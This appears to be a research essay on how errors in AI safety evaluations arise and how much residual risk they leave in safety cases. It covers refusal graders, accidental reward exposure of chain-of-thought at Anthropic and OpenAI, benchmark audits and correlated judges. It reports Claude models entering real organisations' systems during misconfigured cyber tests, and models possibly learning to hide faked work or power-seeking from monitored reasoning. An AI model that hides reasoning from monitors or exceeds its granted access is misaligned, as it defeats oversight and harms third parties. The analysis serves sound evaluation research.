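Deciding whether a model refused is a narrower question, and good graders agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested graders on 200 replies from 32 models. A grader model trained for the task agreed with the human labels on 90.0% of the replies, while two people agreed with each other on 90.5%. A keyword list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

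Excluding disputed replies makes a grader look more accurate. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a grader matched the human label on 96.3% of the replies on which all annotators agreed, but on 89.5% when the researchers included the disputed replies and used the majority label. Many of the disputed replies complied only in part, and these may matter most in a safety test.

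*The Alignment Veto* (2025) rechecked the largest number of replies graded as refusals, 218,901 from 26 models. A second automated screen judged that 36.5% were probably not refusals. In a sample, human reviewers confirmed 123 of 138 such judgements and disputed none of the 345 replies that the screen had accepted as refusals. Those checks suggest that about a third of the replies were wrongly graded as refusals. Correcting the grades changed the results mainly for two models that often write long, hedged, off-topic replies. In a test of safeguards, a grader that counts such replies as refusals makes these models look safer than they are.

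### Rewarding and punishing the written reasoning

Other errors occur before anyone runs a safety test. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns high rewards. Researchers call one attempt at a task an episode or a trajectory. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers search it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive.

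A model's reasoning is more trustworthy evidence if training has never rewarded or punished it. Suppose a model writes that it will fake part of a task because nobody checks that part, and the reward code detects this and lowers the reward. Training may then make the faking rarer, or it may only make the model mention it less often. If the model fakes its work in 100 attempts both before and after this training, but mentions it in 80 of them before and 40 after, a search for these mentions will find half as much faking although the behaviour hasn't changed. This error understates the faking and affects every later test that relies on the reasoning.

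Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April for Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected office tasks, tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases this code included preference models, which are trained to score replies. The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

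Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. In a test where a model must complete a hidden side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview is also more capable than those models, so the difference can't be attributed to the training error. In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. The model evidently wasn't hiding information in the exact wording, but this test can't reveal thoughts that it left out.

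Anthropic doesn't say when the error began or when it noticed. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the disclosure came about two months after the release of an affected model, and longer after its training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other such problems. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, near the end of training. With the older Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to keep the reasoning away from the reward.

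Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. It suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If an error affects 8% of episodes, such a sample will include at least one affected episode more than 99.9% of the time. For the smaller error, the chance is at most about 1%, so finding it would have required another method.

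The errors have limited consequences for Anthropic's safety argument. Anthropic already says in its risk report that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. The report relies on a weaker claim, that the model can't do much complicated step-by-step reasoning on a subject without writing about it. Redwood Research agrees that the report depends little on the model's reasoning, and doesn't take the errors as typical of how carefully Anthropic handles the more central parts of its safety work.

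### OpenAI's follow-up tests

In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI then disclosed the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, grader models in some of OpenAI's training runs could see the reasoning of the model being trained. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI found the mistake by building a tool that detects such grading and running it on past training runs.

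Outsiders also didn't know about the mistake for at least a month after the model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, came out on 5 March, and Redwood Research's praise came after Anthropic's disclosure on 7 April. Meanwhile, OpenAI had used this model's reasoning as safety evidence. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a new measure of whether a model can deliberately steer what it writes in its chain of thought. Reasoning models almost always failed, which OpenAI called encouraging. But training could remove admissions from the reasoning even if the model can't steer it on request.

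OpenAI ran three kinds of follow-up test. First, it compared rewards from graders that could see the reasoning with rewards from graders that could not. These agreed about as often as graders without access agreed with each other when OpenAI varied their prompts slightly. Second, it tracked a score for how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and the score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Third, it repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was again unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

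The third kind of test deliberately exposed reasoning to the reward to see how much exposure it takes to change a model's reasoning. Various amounts of exposure did not change the properties that OpenAI measured. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the training of any released model did.

Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the mistake did little harm, since a large effect would have been visible. Its reviewer describes a small effect that all the tests could miss. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The graders would still agree on almost all trajectories and the monitoring score would hardly change, but the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish. By Redwood Research's figures, this would involve 0.1% of 1.5% of trajectories, or 15 in a million.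 The review gives 150 in a million, which is ten times too high and makes the scenario look more threatening than its assumptions imply. Still, training runs are so large that even 15 in a million trajectories could be a lot of training.

The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have added about the risk of deploying the affected models. This figure is his personal judgment, not a measurement. He put the chance that the training had taught the models to hide a wish for power, or something similarly worrying, at roughly 3%. Even if these models did little damage themselves, their developers could have missed a warning sign, and later models trained on their outputs could also learn to hide such motives.

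The estimate also depends on trusting OpenAI. The company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but it kept the amount of training secret for commercial reasons and supported some claims with evidence it did not share. The reviewer says the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. He also thinks other causes may matter more than the accidental grading, such as rewards for a model's final answers, which can also change its reasoning, and the training of new models on the outputs of old ones.

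### Test environments that were not isolated

Testers try to keep the practice systems in cyber evaluations separate from the internet. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

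In Anthropic's cases, the models had internet access from the start because a third-party evaluation environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the models were working on capture-the-flag tasks and had been told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access.

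Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of 141,006 reviewed runs, six of which were involved in the three incidents. Four of the six affected the same organisation. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before the review. According to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

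Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could potentially have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model reached the internet and then entered somebody's system. This rate doesn't cover evaluations outside that group. It also doesn't measure how often environments are misconfigured, because it leaves out runs in faulty environments where the model never used the connection or used it only to look something up. Measuring that would require testing the isolation of a random sample of environments.

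The misconfiguration also makes the test results harder to interpret. A model that spends its time on the wrong system may fail a task it could have solved. A model with internet access may find help that the testers meant to withhold. The incidents are weak evidence that a model would knowingly attack a real company, because the testers had told it that nothing in the test was real. They are better evidence of what the models can do, since the systems they entered were real.

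In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so this was not a case of testers wrongly believing that a model was isolated.

### Why disclosures give no error rate

Counting these cases is a poor way to compare developers. An error becomes public only if the developer looks for it, finds it and decides to publish it. Outsiders also don't know how many training runs and test environments each developer has. Suppose two developers each have ten faulty pipelines. One searches, finds six and publishes three, while the other never searches. The public record then shows three errors for the first developer and none for the second.

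Redwood Research's praise for OpenAI was an example of this problem. At the time, Anthropic had disclosed that it had trained on its models' reasoning and OpenAI had not, so OpenAI appeared more careful. The difference disappeared once OpenAI had a tool for finding such training. Disclosures also prompt other disclosures, as OpenAI's did in July, and Anthropic encouraged other developers to run similar reviews. A cluster of reports may therefore come from more searching rather than more errors.

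The 8% and the 1.5% are each the share of a developer's training affected by one known error. Averaging them would not give a base rate, because neither figure shows how likely another model's training is to contain such an error.

The disclosures can be read as evidence that the checks work. OpenAI systematically searched its old training runs and asked outsiders to criticise its analysis before publishing it. Anthropic reviewed its evaluation records without waiting for a complaint. Both companies published findings that embarrassed them, and punishing them for this would give other developers a reason to keep quiet.

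The other reading is that repeated errors show the checks are inadequate. Anthropic had already found one error that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning, but a much larger one later affected Mythos Preview. The company reviews its training environments for faults in advance, but it hasn't measured how well the review works and knows that some faulty environments got through. Anthropic says in its own risk report that the errors in its processes reflect a level of rigour that would not be enough for more capable models. Redwood Research thanks Anthropic for its openness but calls its processes inadequate.

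Both readings can be right, because finding errors and preventing them are different abilities. The cases are better evidence that the two companies can find errors than that they can prevent them, since both found these errors only after training the models or running the tests. A safety case usually has to be ready before release, when a result may look clean only because the developer won't discover the fault until months later. If a developer has disclosed no errors, a reader should ask what it searched and how, because the lack of disclosures is almost no evidence about its pipeline if it hasn't looked.

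## Which checks find errors, and how many they miss

A developer that searches its evaluation pipeline and finds no errors has learned little unless the search was likely to find any that existed. The five kinds of check below are ordered roughly from least work to most.

| Check | What it involves | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with known outcomes | The grader must pass a reference solution and fail an empty answer | Broken tasks, graders that accept empty work, crashes recorded as successes | Tests that are too strict, wrong answer keys, under-elicitation |
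| Reading transcripts | A person reads the record of what the model did | Cheating, refusals, timeouts, missing tools | Wrong keys outside the reader's expertise, mistakes in the statistics |
| Automated audit | A language model compares the instructions, reference solution, grading code and environment | Contradictions between these files, missing instructions, some wrong keys | Faults that appear only when the task runs, under-elicitation |
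| Rerunning the code | The same code runs again, on stored outputs or with new attempts | Results that depend on chance, changed websites or packages, misreported numbers | Any mistake that the code repeats each time |
| Independent reimplementation | Another team writes its own harness or analysis | Coding mistakes in the harness, grader or analysis | Faults in the tasks or answer key, misunderstandings that both teams share |

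More expensive checks are not always better. Rerunning METR's time-horizon code, for example, would only have repeated the mistaken penalty. Regrading stored outputs, as Chen did, can cost far less than running the model again.

Known-outcome tests and transcripts both show only a sample of what the pipeline does, so they can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects a share *f* of attempts, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* randomly chosen attempts is

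$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

Someone who reads 30 transcripts has a 96% chance of seeing a fault that affects 10% of attempts, but only a 26% chance if it affects 1%. The reader also has to recognise the fault. If the grader rejected a correct flag, the attempt looks like an ordinary failure unless the reader knows the correct flag.

### What BenchGuard finds for $15

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, an automated auditor for benchmarks in which agents write and run code. For each task, one call to a language model compares the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment. Many faults are visible only in such a comparison. BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's developers confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions required drugs to be given in a text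 notation for chemical structures, but the grading script checked for the drugs' names. Several rounds of human review had missed this.

A better measure of recall comes from 50 bioinformatics tasks in another benchmark, BIXBench. Independent experts had revised 17 of these tasks, and Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 exactly (83.3%), at a total cost of $14.38. The best single model identified 13 (54.2%). With so few issues, the 95% confidence interval for the combined result is wide, from about 64% to 93%. Of the 24 issues, 21 were missing or ambiguous details in the instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well BenchGuard finds bugs in grading code.

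An issue counts towards the 83.3% if any of the five models reported it, so someone has to review all 383 findings. Of these, 272 did not match the experts' issues. Tu and colleagues sorted through those 272 in under an hour and found strong signs of five further inconsistencies. All five models also flagged a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, which the experts had not corrected. Keeping only issues that at least three models reported would shorten the list but lower recall to 11 of 24 (45.8%).

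BenchGuard normally works from the task files alone. When Tu and colleagues also gave it programs that agents had written for the ScienceAgentBench tasks, the share of the 12 defects that GPT-5.4 identified rose from 58.3% to 83.3%. An agent's program can reveal, for example, that the grader rejects a correct answer because its parts are in a different order. BenchGuard had found the 12 defects, so these percentages don't measure recall on all of the benchmark's faults. On BIXBench, where the models received only short summaries of the agents' work, some found more issues and others found fewer. An evaluator who adds transcripts to an audit should probably supply them in full.

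### Recall on planted errors

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper or benchmark, so researchers usually measure a check's recall (the share of errors it finds) on planted errors. Most of these tests use papers rather than evaluation pipelines, so they are indirect evidence of how well a check would find errors in an evaluation.

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Of the 11 systems he ranked, the best found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting text. In one paper he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. An evaluation report can likewise omit that the testers discarded some attempts, and a checker that reads only the report can't tell that they did.

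Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half of them in machine learning and half in astrophysics. The best reviewer in each field found 81.1% of the errors in machine learning and 70.6% in astrophysics. Two small models trained on real peer reviews found less than 3% in either field. Tools helped with some kinds of error. In the astrophysics papers, Claude found 79.1% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91.1% when it could also write and run code. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10% on the unaltered papers.

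Recall was much lower in *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a test in which language models altered papers from the ICML 2025 conference so that one of each paper's key claims no longer held. Across 713 altered versions, GPT-5 located the error in 39.1% when it could point to ten passages, and in 9.0% when it could point to only one. The rates are low partly by design, because Xi and colleagues discarded errors that were easy to find, meaning those that the model could locate again after planting them. Only 7% of the 9,154 errors that GPT-5 wrote survived filtering.

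Measured recall therefore depends heavily on how the researchers choose the errors. Bianchi and colleagues measured 60% recall for their GPT-5 checker. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and its best configuration found 71.6% of them, according to Litvak.

### Why natural errors may be harder to find

A checker could notice a planted error without understanding it, because the inserted text may not fit the passage around it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model write contradictions into conference papers and asked people to rate 50 of the contradictions. The raters found that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences.

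Natural errors have also survived earlier checks. Suppose a checker finds 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. It would find 60% of the errors in a planted set split evenly between the two. If natural errors start with the same split, but authors and reviewers have already removed 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, then four-fifths of the remaining errors are hard, and the checker finds only 42% of the remaining errors.

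People can also plant only the kinds of error they think of. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a program that checks manuscripts, found 67 of the 68 fake citations and broken cross-references that its developers planted. A language model then judged the program's top findings on real papers, 379 in all, and rated 14% as true, 60% as false and the rest as uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from a different part of the program, which looks up references in databases, so the test with planted errors didn't show how useful the whole program would be.

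Tests on natural errors avoid some of these problems. SPOT, the benchmark in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), contains 91 errors that led to corrections or retractions of 83 papers. Jayaram and colleagues used its mathematics and computer-science papers with errors in equations or proofs. They give the previous best detection rate as 21.1% and report that a single call to a newer model would catch more than half of the errors. The rate may be lower for errors that nobody has found yet, because SPOT includes only errors that somebody noticed, and a model may have seen a retraction notice in training.

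### Updating a base rate after a clean check

Suppose that 20% of comparable results contain a serious error, and that a check finds 70% of such errors and never raises a false alarm. Among 100 results, 20 have a serious error, of which the check finds 14 and misses 6. The 80 sound results also come out clean. If the check finds nothing in a particular result, the probability that it still contains a serious error is 0.06 / 0.86, or about 7%. For a base rate π and a recall *r*, the remaining probability is

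$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{1-\pi r}$$

With a recall of 40%, about what GPT-5 achieved in FLAWS, the remaining probability is 13%. With a recall of 90%, it is 2.4%.

In practice, few checks flag nothing. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers in the run that found 71 errors. A "clean" result from such a check usually means that a person read the comments and dismissed them. If that person dismisses one real error in ten, the recall of the whole procedure falls from 70% to 63%, and the probability that an error remains rises to 8.5%.

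Average recall can also mislead when a check finds one kind of error much more easily than another. Suppose that 10% of results contain an understating error and another 10% contain an overstating one. A set of known-outcome tests might find 95% of the overstating errors, because an agent that does nothing exposes many of them, but only 20% of the understating ones. If the tests find nothing, the probability of a serious error of either kind falls from 20% to 9.6%. But the probability of an understating error falls only from 10% to 9%, so the check adds almost no support to a developer's inability argument.

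### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second check helps only if it finds errors the first one missed. In the example with a base rate of 20%, a second check that finds 70% of the missed errors lowers the remaining probability of an error from 7% to 2.2%. If it finds only 10% of them, the probability is still 6.3%.

The classic evidence that independent work can fail in the same way comes from software engineering. Engineers had proposed having separate teams each write a version of a critical program, then running the versions together and using the majority's answer. They assumed that the versions would rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that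 decides whether to launch a missile interceptor.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, all 27 versions of a program first passed 200 tests with known outcomes. On a million further test cases, 21 versions failed at least once, and two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. About half of the faults found involved more than one version. In four versions, for example, the programmer had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer stores numbers with limited precision.

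In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, 21 later failed on at least one of a million cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle enclosing them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

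Combining programs still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from each possible group of three, the average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million cases. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed failures unique to one program but not those shared by most of the group. Similarly, an independent reimplementation of an evaluation harness is likely to expose one programmer's slip, but not a misunderstanding that both programmers took from the same ambiguous specification.

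AI models that judge answers share mistakes too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a panel of ten judges is equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors remain when the judges come from different model families or get different prompts. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*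 (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors.

A majority vote can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose that model's answer.

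Pooling the models' findings worked well for BenchGuard and in Litvak's test because it keeps a finding even if only one model reports it, but it doesn't catch errors that all the models miss. In Litvak's test, all 11 systems missed seven of the 100 errors. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing even one would have been about 1.5%. Running the same model three times did not find additional errors either. After an automated audit, an evaluator will therefore usually learn more from a different kind of check, such as having an expert solve some of the tasks independently, than from having another model read the same files.

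### Surprising scores and reassuring ones

Evaluators tend to investigate surprising scores and accept reassuring ones. For example, disappointing results led Anthropic to examine CORE-Bench and OpenAI to examine the ARC-AGI-3 harness. In tests of dangerous capabilities, surprising scores are usually high, so developers mostly look for faults that raised them.

Suppose that developers run 1,000 such evaluations, and half of the models are dangerous. Faults make 50 of the dangerous models look safe and 50 of the safe ones look dangerous. If the developers recheck only the 500 alarming results and correct 70% of the errors among them, the number of wrong results falls from 100 to 65, but the same 50 dangerous models still pass. If they rechecked the 500 reassuring results instead and corrected the same share of errors, only 15 dangerous models would pass.

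Rerunning a test selectively can bias the result even when the pipeline works correctly. A model whose true score is exactly at the danger threshold will score above it in about half of runs. If the developer repeats the test only after a high score and reports the second result, the reported score will be below the threshold about 75% of the time.

Developers can reduce this bias by choosing the checks before they see any scores and applying them equally to high and low results. If they can't check everything, they can check a random sample of the reassuring results. An audit like BenchGuard's can take place before any model takes the test, so the scores can't influence which tasks the audit covers. People still decide which of its findings to act on, and they should do so before the test too.

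## From error rates to doubt about a safety case

Checks lower the chance of a serious error but never to zero, and a safety case that states a very low risk should include whatever chance remains. Ord and colleagues give a formula for doing this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

A safety report normally gives only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose a developer puts that risk at 1 in 10,000, the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 2% if it is. The overall risk is then

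$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.02 \approx 0.0011$$

or about 1 in 900, eleven times the stated figure.

The possibility of a flaw contributes 91% of that total. Halving the stated risk would lower the total only to about 1 in 950, while halving either the chance of a flaw or the risk if there is one would lower it to about 1 in 1,700. The correction matters much less when the stated risk is higher. For example, a stated risk of 1% would become 1.05%.

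At the other extreme, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a stated risk this small, nearly all of the real risk comes from the chance that the physics or the calculation is wrong.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, doubt about an argument means the true risk could be lower than stated as well as higher. But when the stated risk is 1 in 10,000, the true risk can be lower by at most 1 in 10,000, while it can be higher by far more.

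### A flawed argument can have a true conclusion

The formula allows for a flawed argument whose conclusion is still true. The safety report for an earlier accelerator, the RHIC in the United States, relied on an analysis by Dar and colleagues, which put the risk of creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. Part of the evidence was that the Earth and other bodies had survived similar collisions in nature. After the RHIC had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a serious gap in this argument. Nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the risk was tiny still held.

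A faulty grader removes some of the evidence that a model is safe, but it does not make the model dangerous. A reader's estimate of the risk moves back towards what it would have been without the test.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. In a cyber evaluation, the theory might be that AI systems that fail practice challenges would also fail in real attacks. The model covers the choice of tasks, threshold and tools, and the calculation covers grading and statistics. Rechecking the calculation won't reveal a mistake in the theory or the model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, a mistake they could not have found by checking their arithmetic.

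### Confidence in a chain of claims

Each step in an argument adds a chance of error. The RHIC analysis took about 30 steps, so even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, far more than the risk the analysis was meant to rule out.

Barrett and colleagues worked out how this affects a fragment of the cyber-misuse case that Goemans and colleagues drafted. In the fragment, the developer claims that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. This depends on three further claims, that it could detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within another five, and shut the system down within one more. The argument has seven parts: the evidence for each of these three claims, a reason to think that the evidence supports each one, and a final step that connects the three claims to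 the conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues wanted to know how much confidence each part needs for 95% confidence in the whole. They took two rules from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), in which Bloomfield and Rushby set out a method for building and assessing safety cases. The product method multiplies the confidence in each part. If all seven parts have the same confidence *p*, then

$$p^7 = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.9927$$

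The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, where a doubt is one minus the confidence. The doubt about the whole can't exceed the total:

$$7(1-p) = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.9929$$

Both methods therefore require about 99.3% confidence in each part. With 95% confidence in each of the seven parts, the product is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, and the sum of doubts guarantees only 65%. Barrett and colleagues also tried less optimistic numbers, such as 60% confidence that monitoring would detect every new attack within a day. The product method then gave about 20% for the whole fragment, and the sum of doubts gave zero.

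They caution that both the product method and the sum of doubts apply to independent parts that must all hold. The product method does need independence, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit on confidence however the parts are related, because it counts overlapping doubts more than once. If seven parts each have 95% confidence, confidence in the whole can be anywhere from 65%, when no two parts ever fail together, to 95%, when all seven always fail together. The three tasks in the fragment might share a team and a budget, so their failures probably overlap, and 70% may be somewhat too low.

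Because every part must hold, adding a claim to the argument can only lower the calculated confidence, so a developer who spells out every step appears less sure than one who skips some. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors compensate by raising the result by hand, which makes the result more subjective. Confidence can also be higher if several separate arguments support the same claim, because the conclusion can still hold if one of them fails.

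### From a benchmark score to a safety claim

Measured error rates help estimate the chance of a flaw. Suppose a model solves 40% of 400 cyber challenges, and its developer considers a model dangerous at 50%. With 400 challenges, chance alone would very rarely move the score by ten points. The developer puts the risk of a catastrophic attack at 1 in 10,000 if the model is below the threshold and 2% if it is above. A flaw matters here if it hides at least ten points of the model's ability.

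| Step | Assumption | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation has an error that noticeably changes the score | 30% of comparable evaluations | 30% |
| The error understates the model's ability | Two-thirds of such errors | 20% |
| The error is large enough to hide ten points | A quarter of understating errors | 5% |
| The error survives the checks | Checks find 40% of such errors | 3.1% |

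Nobody has measured the first rate for private cyber evaluations. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, and Zhu and colleagues found problems with outcome validity in seven of ten hand-picked benchmarks. These results make 30% plausible, but it could easily be wrong.

There is less evidence for the second and third assumptions. Private tasks rule out memorised solutions, a common cause of inflated scores, so most of the remaining errors may well make scores too low. The size of the errors varies a great deal. Repairs to Terminal-Bench changed scores by at most 12 points, while Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose by 53 points after corrections and a change of scaffold.

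The last step updates the 5% after a clean check. The assumed recall is low because checks with known outcomes are poor at finding understating errors. The overall risk is then

$$0.969 \times 0.0001 + 0.031 \times 0.02 \approx 0.00071$$

or about 1 in 1,400. Without the checks it would have been 1 in 900, as in the first example. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

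| Input and its original value | Lower value | Overall risk | Higher value | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations with a noticeable error (30%) | 10% | 1 in 3,300 | 60% | 1 in 740 |
| Share of errors that understate (two-thirds) | One-third | 1 in 2,500 | 90% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Share of those that hide ten points (a quarter) | 5% | 1 in 4,500 | 50% | 1 in 740 |
| Recall of the checks (40%) | 0% | 1 in 910 | 80% | 1 in 3,300 |
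| Risk if the model is above the threshold (2%) | 0.2% | 1 in 6,300 | 20% | 1 in 160 |
| Stated risk (1 in 10,000) | Zero | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 630 |

The risk if the model is above the threshold has the largest effect, partly because its plausible range is wide. Error audits provide no information about it. Ord and colleagues also consider this risk the hardest part of their formula to estimate. The most useful rows for a developer are probably the share of errors that hide ten points and the recall of the checks, because the developer can act on both.

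The example covers only errors in the test itself, but the challenges may also be a poor guide to real attacks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that one published inability case had only weak support for the step from test results to real attacks. Suppose there is a separate 10% chance that a model below the threshold could still help a real attacker, and that the risk in that case is the same 2%. The overall risk rises to about 1 in 380. A perfect harness and grader would then lower the risk only to about 1 in 480, so the developer should work on the link between the test and real attacks first.

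### How a wide margin absorbs errors

A reported score well below the threshold can survive fairly serious errors. Suppose a grader rejects a share *e* of correct solutions. A model whose true score is *T* then gets a reported score of *S* = (1 − *e*)*T*. To hide a model that is exactly at the danger threshold, the grader must reject

$$e = 1 - \frac{S}{T}$$

| Reported score, with a threshold of 50% | Share of correct solutions the grader must reject |
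|---|---|
| 45% | 10% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 80% |

For comparison, at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have a material flaw, and OpenAI judged 27% to 34% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken. If every broken task rejected all correct solutions, a dangerous model could score as low as 40% at the SWE-Bench Pro rates, but not at the 16% rate. It could not score as low as 30% at any of these rates. It could not score as low as 20% even if 42% of the tasks were faulty, which is the share of FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed.

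Harness and elicitation errors can be larger. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 2.9 times as high when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old text. With an error of that size, a model with any measured score above about 17% could be dangerous. Most corrections are probably smaller, since people heard about this case because the effect was so large.

A safety margin does not protect against an evaluation that fails completely. If a harness records every attempt as a failure, the score is zero, which looks like the widest possible margin. A developer who relies on a very low score therefore needs to show that the same harness records successes on tasks the model can certainly do.

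Developers can set a warning level below the danger threshold, for example at 30% when the threshold is 50%, and require more evidence for any model that scores above it. In the worked example, a wider margin might reduce the share of understating errors large enough to matter from 25% to 5%. The overall risk would then fall to 1 in 4,500, a bigger improvement than raising the recall of the checks to 80%.

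Even if nothing is wrong with a test for rare behaviour, it may offer little room for a margin. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result can change a reader's belief. Its example is a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, in which the model never gives a harmful reply. If the model's true rate of harmful replies is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, the clean result is only 7% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so it divides the odds of the higher rate by 14. If the true rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the result is 77% as likely at the higher rate and barely changes the odds.

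Grading errors weaken this evidence further. FAR.AI's grader missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. At that miss rate, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 400 graded perfectly, and the clean result divides the odds by about 7 instead of 14.

### When two tests fail together

Developers can also run a second test and hold back the model if either result is alarming. A dangerous model would then be released only if both tests missed it. If each test misses it 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time.

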